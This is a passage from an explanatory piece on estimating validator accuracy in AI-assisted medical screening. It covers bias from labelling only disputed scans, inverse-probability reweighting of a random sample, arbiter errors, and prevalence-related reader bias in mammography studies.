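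On the disputed scans, A is therefore right 69% of the time and B 31%. Log-odds weights based on these scans alone would be 0.81 for A and −0.81 for B, instead of 2.20 and 1.39. Because B's weight is negative, its votes would count against the answer B chose. Whenever A and B agreed, their weights would cancel and the score would be zero, although their shared answer is right 97% of the time.

A validator's accuracy on disputed scans depends on how accurate the other validators are. B is right on less than half of these scans only because the validator it disagrees with is more accurate. Three validators that are each 80% accurate would each be right on 60% of the scans they split on, so each would get a weight of 0.41 instead of 1.39.

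Errors in the arbiter's verdicts distort the record further. If a hospital treated every verdict as the truth, each of the 93 dismissed cancers in London would count as a false alarm by the AI. The German study had a similar problem because it counted a woman as free of cancer if the consensus meeting did not recall her. A cancer that the meeting dismissed or that every reader missed could not appear in the results, so the sensitivity of two readers plus AI was 100% by definition. Following women for several years avoids this circularity but delays the results.

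### Random samples and reweighting

The hospital also has to label a random sample of agreed cases to correct for learning only from disputed ones. Audits of unanimous cases already provide such labels. Suppose the hospital labels all 260 disputed scans and a random tenth (74) of the 740 agreed ones. Both validators would be right on about 72 of those 74 scans and both wrong on about two.

| Estimated accuracy | Disputed scans only | With the sample added | With the sample reweighted |
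|---|---|---|---|
| Validator A | 69% | 75% | 90% |
| Validator B | 31% | 46% | 80% |

Adding the sample without reweighting still leaves B's measured accuracy below 50%, because disputed scans remain heavily overrepresented. Reweighting counts each scan 1/p times, where p is its chance of being labeled. A disputed scan is always labeled, so it counts once. A sampled agreed scan had a 1 in 10 chance, so it counts ten times. A's weighted total of correct answers is then 180 + 10 × 72 = 900 out of 1,000, which matches its true accuracy.

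The weighting makes the estimates noisier, because each shared error in the sample also counts ten times. If the sample happened to contain four such errors instead of two, both estimates would fall by two points. Sensitivity is harder to estimate, because bleeds are rare among scans that both validators clear, and a single bleed in the sample would count as ten.

Reweighting works for any sampling plan that gives every case a known, nonzero chance of being labeled. If the hospital never checks unanimous "clear" verdicts, no reweighting can show how many bleeds they miss. A simpler option is to calculate the weights from a random sample of all scans and ignore the other arbitrations, but this wastes most of the labels.

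Sossavi and colleagues reweighted their results because they had deliberately included more cancers than ordinary screening would find. Of the 440 breasts in their experiment, 95 (22%) had cancer, compared with the 0.6% they assumed for ordinary screening. Each breast with cancer therefore counted as about 0.03 of a case and each one without as about 1.27. With the AI as first reader, the second readers recalled about 34% of breasts in the experiment, or 20.8% after reweighting. With human first readers, the reweighted rate was 16.8%. Both reweighted rates are far above the roughly 4% in the London study, which may be partly because the readers had no earlier mammograms.

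Another part may be that people read differently when they expect to find more cancers, which reweighting cannot correct. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* compared judgements of the same 758 mammograms. Radiologists flagged 34% of them during ordinary screening, while radiologists working without AI flagged 59% in a reader study where half of the women had cancer. An arbiter who knows that every case is disputed may similarly become quick to suspect a problem, or to dismiss one. The hospital can reduce this effect by mixing the randomly sampled scans into the arbiter's queue without identifying them.
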